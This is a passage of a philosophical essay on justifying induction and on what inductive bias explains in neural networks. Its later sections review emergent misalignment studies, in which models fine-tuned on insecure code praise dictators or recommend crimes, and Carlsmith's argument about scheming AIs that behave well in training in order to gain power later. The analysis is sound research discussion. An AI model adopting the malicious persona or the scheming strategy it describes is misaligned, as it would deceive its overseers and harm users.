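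For example, chemists who have melted a few samples of bismuth at 271 °C can infer that all bismuth melts at that temperature, because samples of the same element generally agree in such properties. The inference is still not deductive, since some elements have several forms with different melting points and bismuth could turn out to be one of them.

On this view, facts about the air and the ground support the smoothness penalty in the earlier temperature example, but no such facts support it for the heater's switch. We don't need to ask whether smoothness is a good bias in general.

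The supporting fact needs support too. Chemists believe that elements are uniform because each consists of atoms of one type. Their evidence for this comes from many experiments, whose interpretation relies on further facts. Norton admits that this is a regress but denies that it is harmful, because tracing the support for a fact leads to other facts in science, whereas someone who justifies one general rule of inference by another soon runs out of plausible rules.

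Critics including Elliott Sober, Samir Okasha, John Worrall and Thomas Kelly think the regress is harmful. Kelly considers a person about to make their first inductive inference. They know only particular observations and what follows deductively from them. None of this is general enough to support an inference to anything they have not observed, so the first inference has no support, and it is hard to see how later ones could get any.

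Norton replies that nobody knows whether there ever was a first inductive inference. Human reasoning may have developed gradually out of something else, just as chickens evolved gradually, with no first chicken. He also doubts that anyone could make observations without some general knowledge. Even to understand "the ball is red", a person has to know roughly what balls are like and which shades count as red.

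Norton's main reply is that support among scientific claims runs in more than one direction, not just upwards from observations. Astronomers fit an ellipse to the observed positions of Venus because Newton's law of gravity implies that planets move in ellipses. But Newton also showed that one can infer the law from the planets' nearly closed elliptical orbits. Norton compares science to a stone arch, in which each stone stays up because of the stones above and below it. Nobody could build an arch simply by stacking stones, but it stands once it is finished. Scientists can likewise adopt a claim provisionally, use it, and find support for it later.

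Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, describes the theory as ending the regress with facts, which do not need justification the way beliefs do. In the 2014 paper, however, Norton expects each supporting fact to have its own justification. If anything is basic in that version, it is the whole structure.

The arch is a good picture of how established sciences work, but more than one set of mutually supporting claims could fit the same observations. Suppose someone believes that every element's melting point will change in ten years, and adjusts the rest of physics to match. Their claims could also support one another and fit every observation so far. Norton could reply that nobody has built such a rival to science, but this doesn't show that the rival would be false. He is more cautious in the epilogue of a book on his theory, where he writes that if the theory fails to stop the regress, it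 does no worse than every other account of induction.

### Following the best predictors

Hans Reichenbach accepted in the 1930s that Hume's argument was unanswerable and looked for a weaker kind of justification. He compared induction to an operation on a patient who may be incurable. The doctor knows only that if anything can cure the patient, the operation will. Similarly, if an event has a stable long-run frequency, someone who keeps predicting the frequency observed so far will eventually get close to the long-run frequency.

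Henderson describes two problems with this. The first is that many other rules have the same guarantee, including absurd ones. For instance, adding 1,000 divided by the number of observations to the observed frequency makes no difference in the long run but gives ridiculous predictions for years. The second is that some other method, such as consulting a psychic, might do better than induction. Reichenbach replied that we could discover this by applying induction to the psychic's record.

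Gerhard Schurz developed that reply into a theory of meta-induction, which applies induction to methods of prediction instead of directly to events. The learner tracks how well each of the methods available to it has done, and makes its own prediction by taking a weighted average of theirs. Each method's weight is the amount by which it has outperformed the learner so far, and methods that have done worse get no weight.

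Suppose the learner's total loss is 20, and three methods have losses of 14, 18 and 25. Their weights are 6, 2 and 0. If the first method gives a 0.8 chance of rain and the second gives 0.4, the learner predicts (6 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.4) / 8, or 0.7.

Let the loss on each prediction be the distance between the prediction and the outcome, on a scale from 0 to 1. For m methods and n predictions, whatever the outcomes are,

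learner's average loss ≤ best method's average loss + √(m/n)

The proof uses each method's lead over the learner, counting a negative lead as zero. If a method's lead is L and the next prediction changes it by c, the squared lead becomes at most L² + 2Lc + c². The learner's prediction is an average of the methods' predictions weighted by their leads, so its loss is no greater than the same weighted average of their losses. The terms 2Lc therefore sum to at most zero over all the methods. Each c² is at most 1, so the sum of the squared leads grows by at most m per prediction. After n predictions the sum is at most mn, so no lead can exceed √(mn). Dividing by n gives the result.

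With four methods and 10,000 predictions, the learner's average loss is therefore at most 0.02 above that of the best method. The theorem holds whether or not nature is uniform, but it requires that the learner can give intermediate predictions such as 0.7. If the learner had to answer yes or no, a sequence like Putnam's could make it wrong every time.

Schurz then observes that inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals. A meta-inductive learner therefore gives them most of the weight, which in his view justifies using them. His argument takes as given only mathematics, the record of past success, and the aim of predicting as well as the accessible methods allow.

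The guarantee covers a finite number of methods, and it is of little use if all of them are bad. It also concerns average loss over a long series, whereas Hume asked about the next case. Schurz therefore gives a reason to adopt a policy, but not a reason to believe any particular prediction. Suppose one method has been excellent for 10,000 predictions, but nature then changes and a method that used to be terrible becomes perfect. The learner could follow the first method through a hundred failures in a row without violating the guarantee, because the second method's total loss would still be much higher.

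Wolpert replies in his paper on meta-induction that the result is one of several "free lunches" compatible with his theorems. These results concern how the errors of different methods are related, not how large they are on average. Suppose the learner has access to two methods, "always 0" and "always 1". Averaged over all possible sequences, the learner and both methods have the same loss, one half. On a sequence of 1s, the learner beats "always 0" by a wide margin, so "always 0" must beat the learner on other sequences to keep the averages equal. The meta-induction result ensures that it never does so by much. Meta-induction therefore keeps the learner from doing much worse than any method it has access to, but does not improve its average loss.

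Whether the average matters depends on whether all sequences should be weighted equally. As Sterkenburg and Grünwald report, Schurz objects that this weighting is strongly biased. It implies that, with probability 1, 0s and 1s are equally common in the long run in an endless sequence, and no computer program could produce that sequence. This objection adds to the case against treating Wolpert's average as neutral, but it doesn't strengthen the learner's guarantee.

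### Principles without a deeper reason

Some philosophers adopt a principle and accept that nothing deeper supports it. In 2025, for example, the philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposed as a fundamental principle of reasoning that, other things being equal, simpler candidates are more likely to be laws of nature.

It matters that the principle is about which claims are laws, not just which are true. Every circle is an ellipse, so "planets move in circles" cannot be more probable than "planets move in ellipses", although it is simpler. But "it is a law that planets move in circles" could be more probable than "it is a law that planets move in ellipses", because the first does not imply the second.

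Earlier philosophers made similar proposals. Bertrand Russell listed five postulates that he thought inductive reasoning depends on. Arthur Burks argued that there could be several sets of postulates, each belonging to a different inductive method. The difficulty is that people with different postulates would reach different conclusions and have no further reasons to offer each other. Wesley Salmon objected that unjustified postulates make scientific method "a matter of faith".

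Ludwig Wittgenstein doubted that it makes sense to demand a further reason. If no amount of information about the past convinces someone, he asked, what would they count as a reason to believe something about the future? In *On Certainty*, he compares certain propositions to the hinges of a door, which must stay in place for the door to turn. People take such propositions for granted when they investigate other things, without having investigated them first. He also compares them to a riverbed, which guides the water but can slowly shift. Unlike postulates on a fixed list, a proposition that people now take for granted may later become open to question.

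Crispin Wright developed a related view, that people are entitled to accept certain propositions, including the principle of uniformity, without an argument for them. P. F. Strawson argued that proportioning one's beliefs to the evidence is what "reasonable" means, so asking whether induction is reasonable makes no more sense than asking whether a country's whole legal system is legal.

Laurence BonJour's answer to Strawson is convincing. People who ask for a justification of induction want a reason to think its conclusions are likely true, and the meaning of "reasonable" cannot provide one. Strawson himself conceded that whether induction will continue to succeed is a question of fact. Wittgenstein's challenge is harder to answer, since a sceptic who rejects every possible reason has not shown that some better kind of reason is missing.

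An assumption about simplicity also has to specify what counts as simple, and the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, as with Solomonoff's prior. *The Relativity of Induction* (Muhlstein, 2020) concludes from this that simplicity cannot be the foundation of learning. In Muhlstein's view, a learner's starting beliefs come to match the world through a long process in which people, cultures and organisms make observations, revise their beliefs and pass them on.

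A defender of Chen's principle could say that physicists mostly agree in practice about which laws are simple. This is plausible for physics but helps less with neural networks, which may have to learn complicated functions even if the laws of nature are simple.

### Examining a method with itself

Yudkowsky wants every principle to be open to examination. He points out that people can examine their ways of reasoning only by using the ones they have. Someone who wonders whether to trust Occam's razor can check how well it has worked, whether the universe looks like a place where it would work, and how human brains came to favour simple theories. All these checks rely on the razor to some extent. In a follow-up, *My Kind of Reflection*, he concludes that this is acceptable, and that one may use induction to judge whether induction will keep working.

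To show that he is not defending circular arguments in general, he describes a sheet of paper with two sentences. One says that everything on the sheet is true, and the other says that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other, but nothing connects them to helium. People examining their own minds can explain how their brains came to track the world, but no comparable explanation exists for the sheet.

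Philosophers call an argument rule-circular if it uses a rule to show that the same rule is reliable. For example, someone might argue that most inductive inferences have succeeded so far, so most inductive inferences succeed. The conclusion is not among the premises, but only someone who already uses induction will accept the inference.

An anti-inductive learner, which expects the opposite of whatever has happened most often, can argue in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines such beings defending themselves by saying, "Because it's never worked for us before!" Suppose the sun has risen on 1,000 mornings, and each time the learner predicted that it would not. Its rule has failed every time, so when the learner applies the rule to that record, it expects the rule to succeed next time.

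Inductive and anti-inductive learners both approve of their own rules, so a learner's approval of its own rule is not enough to justify it. An inductive learner loses confidence in a method that keeps failing and looks for a better one. An anti-inductive learner trusts its rule only while the rule is doing badly, because if the rule started to work, the learner would conclude that it was about to fail. Anyone who already reasons inductively would see this as a serious defect in the anti-inductive rule, but the anti-inductive learner would not.

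Yudkowsky replies that human minds are not a random sample of possible minds, because natural selection would have quickly eliminated creatures that reasoned anti-inductively. But this is evidence about the past, so the reply works only for people who already accept induction.

He accepts this limitation, saying that no argument could persuade a rock. Henderson describes a similar response by the philosopher David Papineau, who sees an inductive argument for induction as only a check that our beliefs are consistent. Deduction has the same limitation. In a story by Lewis Carroll, a tortoise accepts p and accepts that p implies q, but will not accept q. Achilles gets him to accept the extra premise that if p is true and p implies q, then q is true. The tortoise still refuses to conclude q, because accepting a statement of a rule is different from using the rule.

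Externalists about justification, such as James Van Cleve, hold that a belief can be justified if the rule behind it is reliable, even if the believer cannot show that it is. On this view, in a world where induction works, the inductive learner is justified and the anti-inductive learner is not. This answer is coherent, but it doesn't help anyone find out whether induction works in their world.

A neural network usually has an inductive bias without evaluating it. *Reflective Bayesianism*, a forum post, distinguishes holding a belief from accepting the further beliefs that would justify it. A network that favours smooth functions does something like holding a belief, and its developers have to supply the beliefs that would justify it.

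### Combining the answers

Several of these answers work well together. An engineer who wants to predict temperatures can choose smooth functions based on facts about air and ground, as Norton recommends. She can then use cross-validation to pick the best of several smooth networks, with a guarantee relative to the networks she compared. If she is unsure whether a new weather station is like the old ones, she can run several networks there and combine their predictions by meta-induction.

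However, Norton would not accept every description of what she is doing. He denies that any formal scheme of induction holds universally, whereas Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend general algorithms that take local assumptions as input. His theory also conflicts with a principle of simplicity that applies to all laws of nature, because it implies that simplicity is a good guide only where particular facts make it one.

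Yudkowsky's view excludes any principle that people must accept and never examine. It is compatible with Wittgenstein's riverbed, since people can later examine a proposition they take for granted today. It is also compatible with Chen's principle, as long as physicists remain willing to ask, using all their current methods, whether preferring simple laws serves them well.

Of the five answers, only meta-induction offers much to the anti-inductive learner. The learner can follow a mathematical proof, and the theorem about meta-induction holds for every possible sequence of outcomes. If it applies meta-induction to both its own rule and ordinary induction, it can prove that its long-run average loss will be almost as low as that of the better method. It may still expect its own rule to do better, but even if it is right, using meta-induction would add very little to its average loss in the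 long run.

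## When citing an inductive bias explains a behaviour

In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid* (1673), a candidate for a medical degree is asked why opium makes people sleep. He answers that it has a "dormitive virtue", a power to cause sleep. An appeal to inductive bias can be just as empty. If researchers see a network generalise in some way, infer that it has a bias towards generalising that way, and then cite the bias to explain what they saw, they have only described the behaviour again.

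### Three tests

The candidate's answer does have a little content, because it implies that something in the opium causes sleep, rather than the warm bed in which patients take it. But it gives no way to tell which other substances will have the same effect. Chemists later improved on it by isolating morphine. They can describe the morphine molecule without mentioning sleep, measure how much of it a sample contains before anyone swallows the sample, and remove it to see whether the rest still works. An appeal to an inductive bias should meet similar standards:

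- Researchers can describe the bias without mentioning the behaviour they want to explain.
- They can measure the bias without relying on that behaviour.
- When they change the bias and hold everything else fixed, the behaviour changes. (This is Woodward's test, applied to biases.)

The preference for simple functions that Mingard and colleagues studied in small networks does well on all three criteria. They could define and measure it without training a network, and when they weakened it, trained networks generalised worse.

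Researchers can fairly say that the maze program that went for a yellow gem instead of a red line had a bias towards colour. But if their only evidence is that it went for the gem, the bias does not explain why it did. The bias would begin to explain the choice if the same design also preferred colour to shape in unrelated tasks. Researchers can therefore measure a bias through behaviour, as long as they use it to explain different behaviour.

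### Bad code and bad conduct

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported a result that is often attributed to inductive bias. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws, and the model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as praising dictators or recommending crimes. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20 per cent of the answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that they had registered in advance. Another language model graded the answers for alignment and coherence, so that gibberish would not count as misaligned.

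Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, but with requests that presented the code as material for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't explain it.

A model could fit the original training data either by learning to write insecure code and otherwise behaving as before, or by becoming malicious in general. The objective measures only the answers about code, so it doesn't explain why the model changed so broadly. Saying that fine-tuning has a bias towards the general solution doesn't yet explain it either, because that only restates the result.

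### Is the general solution easier to learn?

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) went further in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, comparing the general and narrow solutions by the size of the weight change each requires, how stable it is, and how much it affects the model's handling of ordinary text. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the general solution was much easier to reach in this comparison, on measures of efficiency and stability.

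A model with two weights illustrates why a broad change can be smaller than a narrow one. Suppose the model's tendency to give bad advice is 2s + m for medicine and 2s for every other topic. Both weights start at 0, and training on bad medical advice raises 2s + m to 1. The narrow solution would leave s at 0 and raise m to 1. But s has twice the effect of m, so gradient descent changes it twice as fast and ends at s = 0.4 and m = 0.2. These weights are about 0.45 from the starting point, while the narrow solution is 1 away. The tendency on other topics also rises to 0.8, although every training example was about medicine.

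The size of a weight change is a good candidate for an explanation because researchers can define it without mentioning misalignment, and it could have turned out larger for the general solution. But the size depends on how the model is written. If an engineer replaced 2s with s/2 throughout, the model could represent the same behaviour, but gradient descent would raise the tendency on other topics only to 0.2. A preference for small changes therefore explains the result only when combined with the fact that, in this network, changing what all topics share takes only a small weight change.

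Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrower solution by varying how the learning rate rose and fell while they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on risky financial advice. They found no schedule that clearly improved behaviour on other topics without raising the training loss. This fits the claim that the general solution is easier, but the experiment can't identify what causes the behaviour because the behaviour hardly changed.

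In the toy model, freezing s would force training to find the narrow solution. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) did something similar with real models in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* by training only three consecutive layers of a network. Training the last three layers generally made unsafe advice spread less to other topics than training the first three, even when the model had learned the bad advice equally well. So where the weights change is part of the explanation, but it is unclear whether this is because it makes the general solution harder to learn.

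### Distance from the training data

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) recorded the numbers inside the original model, called activations, for each of 822 user prompts before any fine-tuning. They then calculated how far these lay from the average for the prompts in the training data. After fine-tuning, the models gave worse answers to prompts closer to that average. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and the severity of the misconduct was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect ordering. For the models before fine-tuning, it was −0.07.

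This is a much better explanation than a bias towards general solutions alone, because the measure exists before the behaviour does. The correlation is somewhat overstated because Li and colleagues reported each network's best-performing layer, though the pattern also appeared in many other layers. In three of the four datasets, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which leaves more room for a bad answer.

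Distance predicts less well when researchers intervene on the prompts. Li and colleagues added a few random tokens to the ends of prompts, which barely altered their meaning but often changed the answers a great deal. In the three models they tested, distance hardly predicted these changes, with correlations between −0.06 and −0.12, so it may only accompany whatever causes the misconduct. They predicted the changes better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, by using a direction in the activations that they had fitted to the fine-tuned models' earlier misconduct. But that direction is less independent of the behaviour, because someone has to observe a misaligned model to find it.

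### Characters learned in pre-training

The rival explanation starts from what the model learned before fine-tuning. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that a language model learns in pre-training to imitate many characters, because predicting text requires modelling the people who wrote it and the people in it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. They predict that training on an example will make the assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that request.

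An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the model starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the assistant is well-meaning rather than malicious. If a malicious programmer is ten times as likely as a well-meaning one to slip a security flaw into someone's code, each example of this multiplies the odds of malice by ten. After three examples, the odds favour malice by about 10 to 1. But if the user had asked for flawed code, both programmers would be about equally likely to write it, so the odds would stay about the same.

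Marks and colleagues use this reasoning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers add an explicit request for insecure code to the training examples. The model then does not become broadly misaligned. The security course in Betley and colleagues' control could have worked the same way.

"The model behaves badly because it has selected a bad character" could be another dormitive virtue. Marks and colleagues mention that wrong medical answers might suggest a malicious assistant or a sarcastic one. The account would fit either outcome, unless someone had worked out beforehand which character the data favoured. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the idea may be more a high-level correlation than a mechanism.

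Evidence from inside the networks makes the account more informative. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that one pattern of activity, a "toxic persona" feature, most strongly controlled the misalignment. They could also use it to predict whether a model would be misaligned. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to be evil, sycophantic or prone to fabrication in one domain, and each trait also appeared in domains outside the training data.

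Nadaf looked for such a pattern before fine-tuning, using a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model processed each answer twice, once with an introduction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the same speaker as careful. The answer was identical both times, so any difference in the activations came from the description. In four unrelated domains, the differences lay in much the same directions, with an average overlap of 0.51, compared with less than 0.001 for random directions.

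Nadaf then intervened on these directions:

| Intervention | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7 per cent |
| Fine-tuning with the directions removed from the activations | 0.0 per cent |
| Fine-tuning with as many random directions removed | 27.5 per cent |
| No fine-tuning, with the directions added to the activations | up to 45.4 per cent |

This meets all three standards better than any other evidence about emergent misalignment discussed here. But removing the directions also stopped the model from giving the kind of bad advice it was trained on, and the score for that narrow behaviour fell from 0.90 to 0. The intervention may have blocked the model from learning any bad conduct, leaving nothing to generalise. Removing the directions after fine-tuning worked much less well and eliminated only about a third of the misalignment.

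Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a switch to a general evil character. When they told the original models to be evil, the severity of the answers had almost no consistent relation to distance from the training data (average correlation −0.08), whereas in the fine-tuned models severity fell with distance (−0.75). They also took the direction associated with misalignment in one model and removed it from a second model trained on different data. This raised the second model's rate of misaligned answers from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3 per cent.

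These results are strong evidence against the idea that a single evil character takes over in every context. A defender of the persona account could reasonably reply that fine-tuning makes a character more likely in some contexts than in others, but they would then have to specify those contexts in advance, as Li and colleagues do with their distances.

So the persona account partly explains the bias and partly renames it. It explains why a broad change might be easy to make. In human writing, someone who sabotages code is more likely than others to be malicious elsewhere, so a network can predict text better if it represents an author's character once and uses it for every topic. In the toy model, this would be why s has such a large effect. The explanation would be complete only if researchers could trace the shared directions to the training text. Nadaf found them in a model that had already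 been trained as an assistant, and leaves open whether they came from pre-training or later training.

### Counting the goals that fit

People also use claims about inductive bias to forecast the goals of AI systems that don't exist yet. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, asks whether such systems will be schemers, which behave well in training in order to gain power later. He thinks that a fairly large part of the case for expecting them comes down to a counting argument. In outline:

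1. Training selects a model that gets high reward.
2. A model can get high reward because it wants something close to what training rewards, but only a narrow range of goals fits this description.
3. A model with almost any ambitious long-term goal could also get high reward, if it understood that scoring well now would help it gain power later.
4. Most of the goals that fit the training therefore belong to schemers.
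5. So, unless training favours the other goals, the model will probably be a schemer.

The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* gives the general form of a counting argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X, "absent any strong reason to expect Ys". An inductive bias towards Ys would be such a reason.

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) objects that the same reasoning would predict that networks never generalise. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new cases than succeed, as the count of functions on the 19-hour clock illustrated. Networks do generalise, so training does not pick evenly from the functions that fit, and there is no reason to assume that it picks evenly from the goals that fit.

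Zhang and colleagues' 2017 experiments on image networks weaken one defence of the counting argument. Some defenders say that networks generalise because people worked hard to find methods that prevent overfitting, and that nobody has yet found the methods that prevent scheming. This is partly true, since engineers did keep the designs that worked. But the networks in the experiments generalised nearly as well without the usual safeguards against memorising.

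A better reply is that success on new cases from the same source doesn't show which of the two kinds of goal a system has. A schemer would also do well on new cases as long as it thought it was still in training. The CoinRun program generalised to levels it had never seen, but still ran past the coin when the coin was moved. However, the program's behaviour supports Belrose and Pope on another point. Vast numbers of goals fit its training, and counting them would not have predicted the very simple one it learned, which was to keep going right.

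The argument also has a looser version, which doesn't assume that all goals are equally likely. In this version, training could produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good explanation of why it won't. Some critics who reject the strict version think the looser one provides weak evidence. That seems about right, because the looser version gives a reason not to dismiss schemers but no estimate of how likely they are.

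How likely they are depends on the measure, meaning the weight that each goal gets in the count. Suppose that one honest goal and 2²⁰ scheming goals, about a million, fit the training equally well. If every goal has the same weight, schemers are a million times as likely. Now suppose that the learning process halves a goal's weight for each extra bit in its description:

| Extra bits in each scheming goal | Odds |
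|---|---|
| 0 | About 1,000,000 to 1 for a schemer |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 for a schemer |
| 20 | Even |
| 30 | 1,024 to 1 against a schemer |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether description length is the right measure for goals. Carlsmith finds the argument from the simplicity of schemers' goals less persuasive than the counting argument, partly because he thinks the benefits of simplicity are quite small. Counting settings of the weights instead of goals could give a different answer, as it does for functions. The list of goals is also partly a matter of choice. Someone who counts making paperclips and making staples as separate goals should also count being helpful briefly and being helpful at length as separate goals, so there would be more than one honest goal.

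Any forecast of this kind, whether alarming or reassuring, relies on a particular bias towards some goals over others. Such a bias can be described without mentioning scheming, for example as a preference for goals with short descriptions. But the evidence that networks prefer simple functions comes mostly from small networks, and it doesn't cover the long-term goals of a system that understands its own training. Belrose and Pope's objection defeats the assumption of equal weights but doesn't establish which weights are right.

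### A bias with no known origin

A bias can meet all three standards even if nobody knows where it comes from. Mukherjee and colleagues found a striking regularity of this kind. They fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 14 billion weights, on bad advice in one domain, and measured how often the models gave unsafe answers there and elsewhere. They then converted each rate to a probit, which is 0 for a rate of 50 per cent, 1 for about 84 per cent and 2 for about 98 per cent. For each pair of domains, the results lay close to a straight line:

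probit of the rate elsewhere ≈ α + β × probit of the rate in the training domain

If α were −0.5 and β were 0.5, for example, a model that gave unsafe answers to half the medical questions would give them to about 31 per cent of the questions in the other domain. If the medical rate rose to 84 per cent, the other rate would rise to 50 per cent.

The fit was good for all 14 pairs of domains, some of which concerned sycophancy rather than unsafe advice. When the researchers calibrated the lines on four models and used them to predict the fifth, the lines accounted for a median of 67 per cent of the variation in unsafe answers and 94 per cent of the variation in sycophancy. Changing the penalty on large weights, or restricting updates to fewer dimensions, barely changed the slope for unsafe advice in the model they examined most closely. Training only the last three layers lowered that slope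 in all ten pairs of domains, by a median of 0.28. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made little difference.

Citing such a line does explain why a model gives unsafe advice about home repairs, but it provides little guidance about when the line will hold. Falcon Mamba mostly followed the same lines as the other models, even though its architecture is quite unlike a transformer. OLMo-3 did not always follow them, and this could not have been predicted from the line itself. When the training domain was extreme sports and the other domain was medicine, OLMo-3's slope was 0.16, while those of the other models were between 0.39 and 0.66.

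Mukherjee and colleagues don't know why the choice of layers matters. To test whether some layers have more control over unsafe behaviour, they added an "unsafe" pattern to one layer at a time. The middle layers had the strongest effect, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth, so differences in control do not explain the earlier result.

Knowing where a bias comes from helps researchers predict when it will weaken. Because they traced much of the preference for simple functions to ReLUs, they had a reason to expect it to weaken in networks with a different activation function. For emergent misalignment, they have mostly had to find the limits by experiment. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code or code as advice in the training examples, keeping the content the same, the rate of misaligned answers fell by an average of 52.5 per cent. Nadaf repeated the comparison between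 insecure code and the security course on the 14-billion-weight model. The insecure code led to misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time and the course material 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, so if anything the original order was reversed.

Developers therefore can't assume that a known line still applies to a much larger model, a new architecture or a different kind of training data. Until someone explains the slope, the safest course is to measure it again by fine-tuning the new model several times.
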